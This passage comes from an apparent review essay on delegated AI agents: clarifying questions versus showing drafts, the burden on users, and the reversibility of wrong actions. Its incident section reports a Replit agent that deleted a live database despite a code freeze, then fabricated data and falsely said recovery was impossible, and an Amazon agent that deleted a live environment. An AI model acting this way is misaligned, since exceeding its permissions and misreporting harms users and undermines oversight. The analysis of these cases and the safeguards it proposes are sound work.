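In the benchmarks' defense, their rules left agents a way to succeed. An agent could name a concrete feature or describe an item fully, and the experiment with complete descriptions confirms that this works in CoShop. Agents seldom did so, even though CoShop's instructions told them that some preferences need examples and others need explanations. The results are good evidence of how agents treat users who cannot answer, but the two papers' only evidence of how many users are like that comes from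 the 25 sweater shoppers.

### A later test of asking against showing

Newer models have overtaken those tested in both benchmarks, so the absolute scores are out of date. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) used some later models and directly compared asking with showing. They studied requests that are stricter than the user's real wishes. For example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8, but would accept 3.3 if meals cost less than 30 dollars. Few people would put such a trade-off in a request, because they don't know what is on offer.

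The agent could show a simulated user a total of up to ten questions and plans, and then had to rewrite the conditions of the request. The researchers knew which plans the user would accept, so they could check how many of these the new conditions allowed. The best agent, built on Kimi K3, allowed about 32 percent of the acceptable plans, with plans further from the borderline weighted more heavily. Adding the one correct trade-off to the original request would have allowed 54 percent.

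Zhang and colleagues then restricted agents to one kind of interaction at a time, with the same model and the same limit on replies. They scored the rewritten conditions from 0 to 100 on how well they admitted acceptable plans and excluded the rest. Agents that showed plans scored 9.7 points higher than agents that asked questions when both used Gemini 3.6 Flash, and 11.2 points higher when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. These differences are large, since the request with the correct trade-off added scored only 21.5.

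Zhang and colleagues compared their simulated user's decisions with those of real people, which *ACCORD* did not do. Twenty participants chose between two trips for a described traveller, one that met the original request and one that broke it. A majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and participants split evenly in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76 percent of the time.

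This supports the simulated user's reactions to plans, but not its answers to questions, because the participants never had to answer any. The simulated user has to reply without numbers or thresholds, so it cannot say "3.3, if the meals are cheap". Its reaction to a concrete plan is more informative under this rule, because the plan already contains numbers. A real traveller might be just as vague, or might name a figure when asked for one.

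### How accurate people's answers are

People who do answer may answer wrongly. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, had participants read the description of an Amazon product and then hid it. A search system then tried to find the product by asking whether particular features were relevant to it, and participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure". In one group of 53 people, 17.3 percent of answers contradicted the description and 9.6 percent were "not sure". In a second group of 48, the figures were 12.2 and 9.5 percent.

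When participants in the first group made a mistake, the system carried on as if they had answered correctly, and 77 percent of them said they stopped because they had found the product. In the second group, the system accepted every answer as given, and only 38 percent gave that reason.

Errors at this rate greatly reduce how much an agent learns from each question. A question that halves the possible profiles yields one bit of information if the answer is always right. If wrong and unsure answers are spread evenly over all questions, it yields only 0.27 bits at the first group's rates and 0.39 at the second's. An agent that could single out one of 16 profiles with four perfect answers would need at least ten on average at the second group's rates, and about 15 at the first group's.

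Errors were concentrated in a small set of questions that participants answered wrongly nearly every time, probably because the questions were ambiguous. An agent could avoid much of the harm by dropping those questions. It could not rely on hesitation to spot wrong answers, because participants took about seven seconds over them and almost as long over right ones. "Not sure" answers took nearly eleven seconds.

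The participants had just read a full description, so the study tests their memory and the clarity of the questions more than their knowledge of what they want. Real shoppers might do better because they don't have to memorise their own wishes, or worse because they have never seen a description of their ideal product. Either way, the finding undermines the assumption in many simulations that the user answers every question perfectly.

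*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested how well people could describe their own preferences. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They could look back at their choices while writing, and they had reason to write carefully because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. Afterwards, they made 13 new choices themselves.

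Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 percent of the new choices from the earlier ones and 71 percent from the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions did. People mainly struggled to find the words, since instructions that an AI wrote for the same task worked about as well as the full set of choices. People also judged their own ability poorly, picking the better of the two agents to act for them no more often than chance.

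These results favour learning from reactions to concrete options, but only by three points. About a quarter of the participants did better with written instructions, so a delegated agent that ignored what users said would serve those people worse. The experiment also didn't include clarifying questions, which might have helped people put their preferences into words. Choosing between lotteries is a narrow test too, because every relevant feature is on the screen from the start and participants can't discover a new one.

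### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Apart from the sweater study, the evidence that asking fails comes from simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely such users resemble people by having 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks from τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulators put more details into each message, were more polite and complained less. A simulated customer might begin with her full name, email address, order number and order date, whereas a real one just said that she needed help with a return.

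All this made the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. On an index of resemblance to people that combined the study's measures, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The bias in CoShop and *ACCORD* may run in a different direction from the bias in τ-Bench, because τ-Bench lets its simulated customer improvise, while the other two have rules that make theirs withhold information. Extra rules do not guarantee that a simulated customer will behave more like a real one. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

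In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can either understate or overstate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They ran 18 retail tasks from τ-Bench with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent had failed the hardest tasks in all five attempts with a simulated user, yet it completed 30.8 percent of them with American participants. On moderately difficult tasks, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulated user and 39 percent with the Americans. Some of the difference on the hardest tasks may be luck, because the researchers had picked those tasks for their five failures, and a few more attempts with the simulated user might have succeeded.

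The same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks also ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent depending on which model played the customer. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and of Indian English. *ACCORD* used a single model as its simulated user, so a different one might have produced noticeably different scores.

Automatic scoring can also mislead. τ-Bench marked some conversations as failures, but people judged 70.6 percent of them successful. CoShop is similarly strict because it counts only the exact item the customer bought. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for similar items, GPT-5.2 scored about 92 out of 100 for clothes, compared with 68 for a random item from an initial search. Many shoppers who didn't get the exact item might have been happy with what they got.

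Participants in both τ-Bench studies played customers with scripted preferences, so the studies can show that simulators talk differently from people, but not whether simulators form preferences the way people do.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

To measure how many preferences a question can reveal before users see a result, researchers would need participants with real preferences of their own, such as travellers about to book a trip. An agent could book the trip with the traveller's money. Every participant would first write an ordinary request. One group would then see a draft itinerary with several features that some people dislike, such as an overnight wait at an airport, and say what was wrong with it. A second group would answer specific questions about those features before seeing the same draft.

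Suppose 40 percent of the first group object to the night between terminals. If about 40 percent of the second group rule it out when asked, and the same people object to it in the draft, the preference was unspoken and a question was enough to learn it. If only 10 percent rule it out when asked but 40 percent object to the draft, most of the objections were triggered by seeing it. The experiment would also show how many people say they would mind but then accept the itinerary. An agent that trusted those answers would reject flights its users would have accepted.

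A third group could receive the same questions with a price or an example attached, to test whether better wording closes the gap. A fourth could answer the plain questions twice, to show how much a second chance helps without new information. To check that the preferences last, the researchers could let everyone change the booking for free for a week. They could also vary how the draft describes the overnight stop, in case the description itself creates the objection.

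Ellis and Huang's experiment already has two of the necessary parts, real stakes and a later set of choices to predict. The main obstacle is sample size, because each of two groups would need about 400 people to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between them, such as 45 against 55 percent.

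## What questions and corrections cost the user

A traveller who can answer an agent's questions may still not want to. The time, attention and annoyance that questions, reviews and corrections cost her make up the user burden. People who favour asking and people who favour inference disagree about how heavy it is. No single figure can settle the matter, because the burden has several parts, and researchers have measured some of them and only assumed others:

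| Cost | When the user pays it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Being interrupted | A question or result arrives while she is doing something else | Laboratory experiments |
| Reading a question and working out an answer | At every question | Timed together, mostly for simple questions |
| Reviewing a draft | At every draft | Timed only as part of whole shopping sessions |
| Noticing an error | At every result, including correct ones | Mostly assumed |
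| Explaining an error | After noticing one | Counted in field data on coding agents, but not timed |

### How many questions people will answer

In the product-search experiment by Zou and colleagues, participants answered questions until they chose to stop. The group whose mistakes the system ignored answered 11.4 questions per product on average, with a median of 7. The group whose mistakes counted answered 21, with a median of 14. Their reasons for stopping also differed:

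| Reason for stopping | Mistakes ignored | Mistakes counted |
|---|---|---|
| Found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Irrelevant questions | 7% | 22% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that people are willing to answer 11 to 21 questions, but these averages partly reflect how long the search took. Someone who found the product after seven questions might have answered ten more. The second group probably answered more questions because their mistakes misled the system. A third of them stopped because they were tired. In a questionnaire afterwards, about half of the first group said they would answer 6 to 10 questions. The researchers also paid the participants, whereas a traveller who delegates a booking is trying to save time and may lose patience sooner.

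Users took an average of 7.1 seconds to answer each question in the first group and 6.2 in the second, so they spent about 80 seconds answering questions to find a product in one group and 130 in the other. These times include reading the question and choosing "yes", "no" or "not sure", and may include looking at the 16 product pictures that appeared with each new question. An open-ended question about what makes a good hotel would take longer to answer.

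In the first group, 84 percent of participants still found the system helpful, compared with 66 percent in the second. The second group was asked more questions and also made slower progress, so the experiment cannot show which of the two put people off.

### When a poor question is worse than none

*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) found that good clarifying questions improved both performance and satisfaction in web search. Poor and mediocre ones did harm, so people might have been better off with no questions.

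A follow-up with 89 people, Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, tested questions of different quality within a search session. In one task, participants looked for information about the city of Bellevue, Washington. A good question asked which Bellevue they meant and listed five possibilities. A poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Some participants saw no questions, and some saw only questions of one quality:

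| Questions shown | Satisfaction out of 5 | Found the system helpful | Seconds per session | Correct results saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 67 | 1.86 |
| Poor only | 3.00 | 22% | 69 | 2.17 |
| Middling only | 3.63 | 50% | 56 | 1.58 |
| Good only | 3.65 | 72% | 90 | 2.96 |

Other participants saw a question after every search, whatever its quality. Their sessions lasted more than 100 seconds on average, and they were no more satisfied than people who saw no questions.

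The differences in satisfaction are small compared with the spread between individuals, and the paper does not mark any of them as statistically significant. Middling questions did harm in the first study but were associated with higher satisfaction in the second. The evidence against poor questions is more consistent, although people who saw only poor questions still saved slightly more correct results than people who saw none.

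Participants could also ignore a question and type a new search. They clicked on an answer to 26 percent of the poor questions and 63 percent of the good ones. An agent that stops work until it receives an answer removes this option, so its poor questions may burden the user more than those in this study did.

### What an interruption costs

In these experiments, the questions were about something people were already doing. Someone who has delegated a booking has probably moved on to other work, so a question from the agent would interrupt it.

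Even a short interruption can slow people down. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes an experiment by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University in which people worked through a simple seven-step computer task. After a five-second interruption, they took longer than normal to complete the next step. *Measuring the after-effects of disruption on task performance* (2017) found that interruptions of 30 seconds to two minutes affected reading comprehension, visual search and monitoring, but not all equally.

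These delays do not necessarily make the whole job slower. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a human resources manager and answer three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on interruptions, participants took about 20.5 minutes per batch when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when not. When interrupted, they made no more errors but wrote slightly shorter emails.

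But the interrupted participants felt worse. On a 20-point scale, their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9, and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5. They also reported more time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose, which could hide a delay after each interruption. An experiment that measured only working time would therefore have missed most of the harm to participants.

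The supervisor's questions caused about as much stress whether they concerned the participant's current work or an unrelated party, so an agent cannot assume that a question about a trip will be harmless just because the traveller is planning that trip. However, the participants were asked a question every two minutes, which a single agent would rarely do, and they had to respond immediately.

An agent can choose a better moment to ask a question. Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001) point out in *The Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance, Annoyance, and Anxiety* that software typically interrupts users as soon as it needs their input. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey instead used predictions of a person's mental load to choose when to interrupt, and found that the timing changed how an interruption affected the person's emotional state. An agent could therefore hold a question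 until the user reaches a natural break, though its own work might have to wait.

### How often coding agents and their users stop the work

Field data show how often such interruptions happen, but not how much each one burdens the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a sample of 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

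Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons, of which these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
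| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code stopped to offer options almost three times as often as it stopped to clarify a vague request. Only 5 percent of user interruptions were to change the requirements, which is the category that best fits preferences users discover during the work. Such preferences may account for a larger share of interruptions, because some corrections in the largest category could also involve them.

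Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent carry out every action without approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in more than 40 percent, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

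Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. These users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. The study doesn't establish that Claude Code asks at the right moments or record how long users spent answering questions or watching the agent. Software is also easier to test and check than most other work.

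Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much users have to review. It covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and in each turn the agent took around ten actions and wrote 2,400 words. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

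The agent did more per request for users with more knowledge of the task. It wrote about 600 words per turn for novices and 3,200 for experts. At 240 words a minute, an expert would need 13 minutes to read each turn in full, so she probably skims much of it. Fewer requests don't necessarily mean less work for the user if each one produces more to check.

### When several agents need the same person

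A user can now run several agents at once, and a question from one agent that takes her a few seconds to answer may delay all the others waiting for her. Wang, Liu and Wang model this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026). Each agent's task is missing one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for an order. The agent may also have work that does not depend on that information, such as comparing suppliers' prices.

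Time passes in equal periods. In each period, an agent can either search existing records or do its other work. It can also send the person a question and keep working or searching while it waits. If a search finds the answer first, the agent withdraws the question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

The more often a search fails, the less likely it is that the records contain the answer. If *p* is the initial probability that they do, and α is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, the chance of success after *k* failed searches is:

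*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30 percent of the time. The chance of success falls to 21 percent after one failure and 14 percent after two. The agent aims to minimize the total cost of delays, searches, notifications and answers.

An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early. Suppose that each period of delay costs 1, sending a question costs 1, answering it costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 50 percent chance that the records contain the answer, and one search is enough to find out. The model then gives these expected total costs:

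| Other work left | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search before asking the person, because otherwise it might sit idle until she replies. If it still has a period of work left, it should ask at once. If the person is available, she can answer while the agent works, so the answer causes no extra delay. Searching instead would use up a period the agent could have spent working.

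The best policy therefore raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. The saving of 0.05 is small and depends on the penalty assigned to interrupting her. If the penalty for sending a question were more than 1.1 instead of 1, the agent should search first in both cases. Wang and colleagues chose these penalties for illustration, and the interruption experiments provide no figures to replace them.

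Ranking questions agent by agent fails because the best question to answer first depends on which others are waiting. Suppose a traveller has three agents, each missing one fact:

- **Agent A** has the most urgent task, at a cost of 4 per period of delay. There is a 75 percent chance that a search of her email would find the fact.
- **Agent B** has a less urgent task, at a cost of 1 per period. A search has a 10 percent chance of success.
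- **Agent C** has the least urgent task, at a cost of 0.5 per period, and only she knows the answer.

If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 rather than 6.14. If C is also waiting, she should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.36 rather than 7.65. A will probably find its own answer by searching while she answers B, so she can turn to C next. If she answered A first, B and C would probably both still be waiting for her. Scores calculated separately for A and B would rank them the same way in both cases, so they can't give the best order in both.

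Wang and colleagues propose a method that calculates how much each pair of tasks delays each other when both depend on the same person. If that person is available half the time and two tasks are stuck until she answers, the second waits two extra periods on average. If delay costs 4 per period for one task and 1 for the other, she should answer the more urgent one first, so sharing her attention adds a cost of 2. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking.

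Most of that advantage comes from planning each task well. A version that planned each task carefully but ignored how tasks delayed each other cost only about 1 percent more in those small sets, though the gap grew to 12 percent with 48 tasks. In a test with language-model agents and a scripted person, when searching was expensive, the full method saved 11.2 percent over that version if the person was seldom available but nothing if she was always available.

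The model leaves out two things that matter for delegation. Its agents never act on a guess, so they cannot make a mistake that the user has to correct later. It also leaves out the fact that people often answer several questions in one sitting, which would make it worthwhile to have the questions ready together.

### Whether agents ask less when the user is busy

An agent can take a user's time into account only if it asks fewer questions when that time is scarce. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested this by removing important details from workplace tasks and letting agents ask a simulated user for them. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 tasks, three times each, with different descriptions of the user in its instructions. Without a user to ask, it completed 39.3 percent of the steps that the benchmark checks:

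| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked the busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting user, and it was selective about which questions to drop. It asked the waiting user 0.99 times per run on tasks it could not complete without the missing detail, but asked the busy user only 0.22 times per run on tasks where it could infer the detail.

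Asking fewer questions made the results worse, but by less than the drop in questions. The 124 questions the agent asked the busy user raised the score by 16.7 points, or 0.13 points each. The 142 additional questions it asked the waiting user raised the score by a further 8.9 points, or 0.06 each. Whether those extra points justified more than twice as many interruptions depends on the value of the user's time, which Pu and colleagues say they did not quantify.

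The agent had instructions to make reasonable assumptions about minor details when the user was busy. The test therefore shows that one model can follow such an instruction, but not that an agent would notice on its own when a user is tired of questions.

Other models in the study needed to ask less often. GPT-5.2, for example, asked questions in 97 percent of runs on the same tasks, compared with 73 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the stricter measure of whole tasks completed, asking helped both models equally, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. A language model that reviewed the exchanges judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too many questions in 38 percent of the runs where it asked any.

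### Whether corrections are cheaper than questions

People who favour acting first can argue that corrections take less of the user's time than questions, because the user has to correct the agent only when it gets something wrong. Answering a question took seven seconds in the product-search experiment. If explaining an error takes a minute, corrections take less time than one question per booking as long as fewer than about 12 percent of bookings need correcting. If the agent would otherwise ask five questions per booking, that threshold rises to about 58 percent. These figures exclude any money or work lost to the error itself.

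It also leaves out the time it takes to notice the error. The traveller doesn't know which booking is wrong, so she has to check every one or accept that she will miss some errors. Spending 20 seconds on each confirmation would take almost as long as answering three questions. Defenders of acting first can reply that she should check the booking even if the agent has asked questions, since it could still make a mistake. If so, only the extra checking that questions would have saved her counts against corrections.

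Usage records can understate the effort that corrections take. Anthropic's interruption rates include only the problems that users noticed, so a low rate could mean the agent made few errors or users missed many. If experienced users interrupt more because they watch more closely, they also make that effort on turns when nothing goes wrong.

Correcting an agent takes knowledge as well as time. Some sessions in Anthropic's June data ran into trouble, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. Novices abandoned 19 percent of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Part of this difference may come from the method, because a model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Even so, the difference suggests that the people who could say least at the start may also find it hardest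 to explain what went wrong.

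## What a wrong action costs and whether it can be undone

If users cannot name every preference in advance and find questions tiresome, an agent might do best to act and let them object, but this is reasonable only when mistakes do little harm, are easy to see and can be undone. Shortening a report while keeping the old version meets all three conditions, because the user can read the result and restore anything she wants back, whereas buying a nonrefundable ticket may meet none of them.

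Whether a mistake gets caught depends on who is watching. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) mentions an AI system that told a restaurant kitchen to cook 260 chicken nuggets. People in the kitchen can easily catch an order like that. If a second AI agent were filling the orders and charging the customers, the mistake might go through.

Common delegated actions differ on all three counts:

| Action | Cost of a typical error | When the user is likely to notice | How to undo it |
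|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a document | A few minutes of rework | At once if the agent marks its changes, perhaps never if it rewrites everything | Restore the earlier version |
| Making a refundable booking | Little or nothing before the deadline | On reading the confirmation | Cancel in time |
| Making a nonrefundable purchase | Up to the full price | On reading the confirmation, which is too late | Resell it or ask the seller for a favour |
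| Sending a message | Anything from embarrassment to a lost client | Often only when the recipient replies | Send a correction, which the recipient reads second |
| Deleting data | Anything from nothing to years of work | When someone next needs the data | Restore a backup, if there is one |

An error that is hard to see can become impossible to undo. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes an agent that follows all of a user's specifications but books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which she has to clear customs and recheck her bags. Nothing in the confirmation looks wrong, so she may discover the problem in the customs queue, long after the deadline for free cancellation. Similarly, restoring a spreadsheet takes seconds but doesn't retract a wrong figure that colleagues have already quoted to a client.

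### Cases in which an agent broke a constraint

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes the code. By his account, reported by SFist (2025), the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, an order to stop all changes. It then fabricated reports and user data, and told him that recovery was impossible. The deleted records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

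Lemkin had told the agent beforehand not to change any code without permission and to show him all proposed changes first, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). A clarifying question would not have helped, because the agent already had the answer. The instruction existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could still delete the database.

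The deletion was easier to undo than the agent had claimed. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. A user who believes such a false claim may give up on data that a backup would have restored. Information about what an agent did and whether it can be undone should therefore come from system records, not only from the agent.

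A second case is less well documented. In December 2025, according to the blog of SureBright, a company that serves online merchants, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage in mainland China of AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. Amazon blamed a person. Any engineer could have told the agent not to delete a live environment, but few people would think to write down something so obvious. SureBright advises listing every action an agent can take and asking whether it needs that permission. Withholding permission to delete protects the system even if nobody remembers to tell the agent not to delete anything.

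Well-documented cases of shopping agents buying things against a user's wishes are harder to find. Lawyers and commentators writing about the problem in 2026 relied largely on invented examples. One reason may be that agents still seldom buy anything alone. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay merchants, in November 2026, but users must approve every purchase, as Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, explains. Wagman imagines a family holiday that stays within its $5,000 budget and goes wrong in several ways. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that ignores an instruction not to buy. The invented examples differ in how much the user could have said beforehand:

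| Example | Source | Could the user have stated the constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a shirt after the user told it to find one but not buy it | Luitel | Yes, and the user did |
| The flights are on the wrong weekend | Wagman | Yes |
| The hotel is 40 minutes from the beach | Wagman | Yes, if the agent had asked about location |
| The agent accepts an airline's counteroffer that removes checked bags | Wagman | Yes, if the user had expected the agent to negotiate over bags |
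| The connection is too short to clear customs and recheck bags | Goodwin | Only if the user knew the rules at that airport |

### How quickly a late answer loses its value

Deleting a database does its damage at once, but an error in a long task usually grows because the agent keeps building on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (May 2026) measured how much getting an answer helps an agent at different points in a task.

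The experiment used 84 tasks from LHAW, a benchmark that removes important details from workplace instructions. The missing detail could be the goal (such as the format of the result), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a date range) or background context. A message beginning "By the way" supplied the detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions the same model needed when it had full instructions. The agents could not ask for the detail, so the experiment measured the effect of timing rather than their skill at asking.

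For comparison, the agents also attempted each task with full instructions and with no clarification. Gulati and colleagues ran every version three times with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and added DeepSeek V3.2 on one of three benchmarks, for a total of more than 6,000 runs.

In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, which meant a CSV file. Without clarification, the models produced JSON, a format intended mainly for programs. When the clarification came 10 percent of the way through the task, they produced a CSV file from the start. When it came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

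Gulati and colleagues express the idea as an upper limit on the value of information:

*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

*V*(0) is the value of the answer before the work begins, and *V*(*t*) is its value at time *t*. *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If 60 percent of those actions depended on the file format, learning the format now is worth at most 40 percent of what it would have been worth at the start. This limit assumes the agent cannot undo its actions.

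The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool-use tasks took 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs took up to 121:

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, tool use | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
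| Goal, code repair | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, code repair | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint, code repair | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10 percent of the work, while clarifying an input stays useful until about halfway. The conclusion about goals fits the tool-use tasks, where an answer about the goal at 10 percent was almost as good as full instructions and one at 70 percent was no better than none. In tasks this short, the 10 percent mark falls on the first or second action, so the agent should settle the goal at or near the start.

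The contrast with inputs is weaker than the conclusion suggests. On the tool-use tasks, both kinds of answer had lost about three-quarters of their benefit by the 30 percent mark. Clarifying an input halfway through still gave a benefit of three percentage points, or about one case in 28.

The paper's summary also states that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than never asking. On code repair, however, agents that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for agents that never learned it. This may be because an agent can revise code it has already written, which would make the work easier to undo than the formula assumes. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, the agents failed so often even with full instructions that timing made little measurable difference.

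Late answers also waste work. On the office tasks, a fully instructed agent would have skipped none of the actions taken before the 10 percent mark, but 21.7 percent of those taken by the 90 percent mark. On the tool-use tasks, the corresponding shares were 38.4 and 52.9 percent. Some of these actions may still have been useful, such as searching a database for the right table.

The models seldom asked early enough when the decision to ask was left to them. In 300 further sessions on office tasks, their instructions warned that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better.

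Every missing detail in the experiment came from a complete set of instructions, so the simulated user could have supplied it at any time. A user with a triggered preference couldn't yet answer a question about it at the 10 percent mark, so for that user the results support showing a small sample early. For example, an agent converting ten thousand records could show the first three in its chosen format before converting the rest.

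### Ways to make acting first safer

Designers can make an action less harmful, more visible or easier to undo. A preview lists what the agent is about to change, such as the files it will delete. With staging, the agent changes a copy, which replaces the original only when the user accepts it. Replit began separating databases after Lemkin's case, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. An agent with access only to a test copy cannot delete the live data, even if it misreads an instruction.

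Where staging is impossible, the agent can do all the preparation and stop just before the step that commits the user. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, worked this way when a reporter for AARP tried it. It found flights, a computer and groceries, but would have paid for them only with the reporter's permission, login and payment details. It also asked whether a different brand of plant-based hot dogs would be acceptable.

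People disagree about how often an agent should stop for approval. The German computer magazine c't, in advice carried by dpa (2026), tells consumers to confirm every purchase manually. Wagman replies that an agent needing approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button". Users may also stop reading what they approve, and in Anthropic's data, experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually. As a compromise, Goodwin recommends that the agent pause only for riskier transactions, such as those with an unusual merchant or amount. By the same reasoning, an agent could book a refundable hotel on its own but stop for approval before buying a nonrefundable flight.

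A spending limit reduces the cost of an error but doesn't make it less likely. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* relays advice to give an agent its own bank account with a small balance and to turn on real-time alerts so that the user notices purchases quickly. But a low limit could make an agent more likely to book an overnight connection the user doesn't want, because those are often the cheapest option.

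A booking that can be cancelled for a refund is much like a draft, but it also holds the price. Suppose a nonrefundable ticket costs 300 euros and a refundable one 340. If the traveller objects in time, the refundable ticket saves her 300 euros. Otherwise it costs her an extra 40. The refundable ticket is the better choice if the chance that she will object before the deadline is more than about 12 percent. The agent can raise that chance by sending the itinerary immediately and stating the deadline. An email program that holds each message for a few minutes before sending it also gives the user time to cancel.

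Undoing an action can destroy other work. According to documentation quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. A user who notices an unwanted change a week later would have to choose between keeping it and losing a week's work. Frequent checkpoints help only if the user spots the error soon or can reverse one change without the others.

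### Approving a basket or signing a mandate

Payment systems for agents let users authorise a purchase either by approving a specific basket or by signing an advance mandate, which sets conditions that a later purchase must meet. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for a standard that Google introduced, covers both.

The merchant first signs the contents of the basket, so neither the agent nor anyone else can alter them unnoticed. The user then reviews the final items and price on a screen run by ordinary code, not by a language model, and approves both the basket and the payment.

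An advance mandate works differently:

1. The user signs a set of constraints before the agent has chosen anything. As Eco lists them, they can include permitted merchants and items, a budget, a range of dates, and rules for repeat purchases.
2. The agent finds something that meets the constraints and signs for it with its own digital key.
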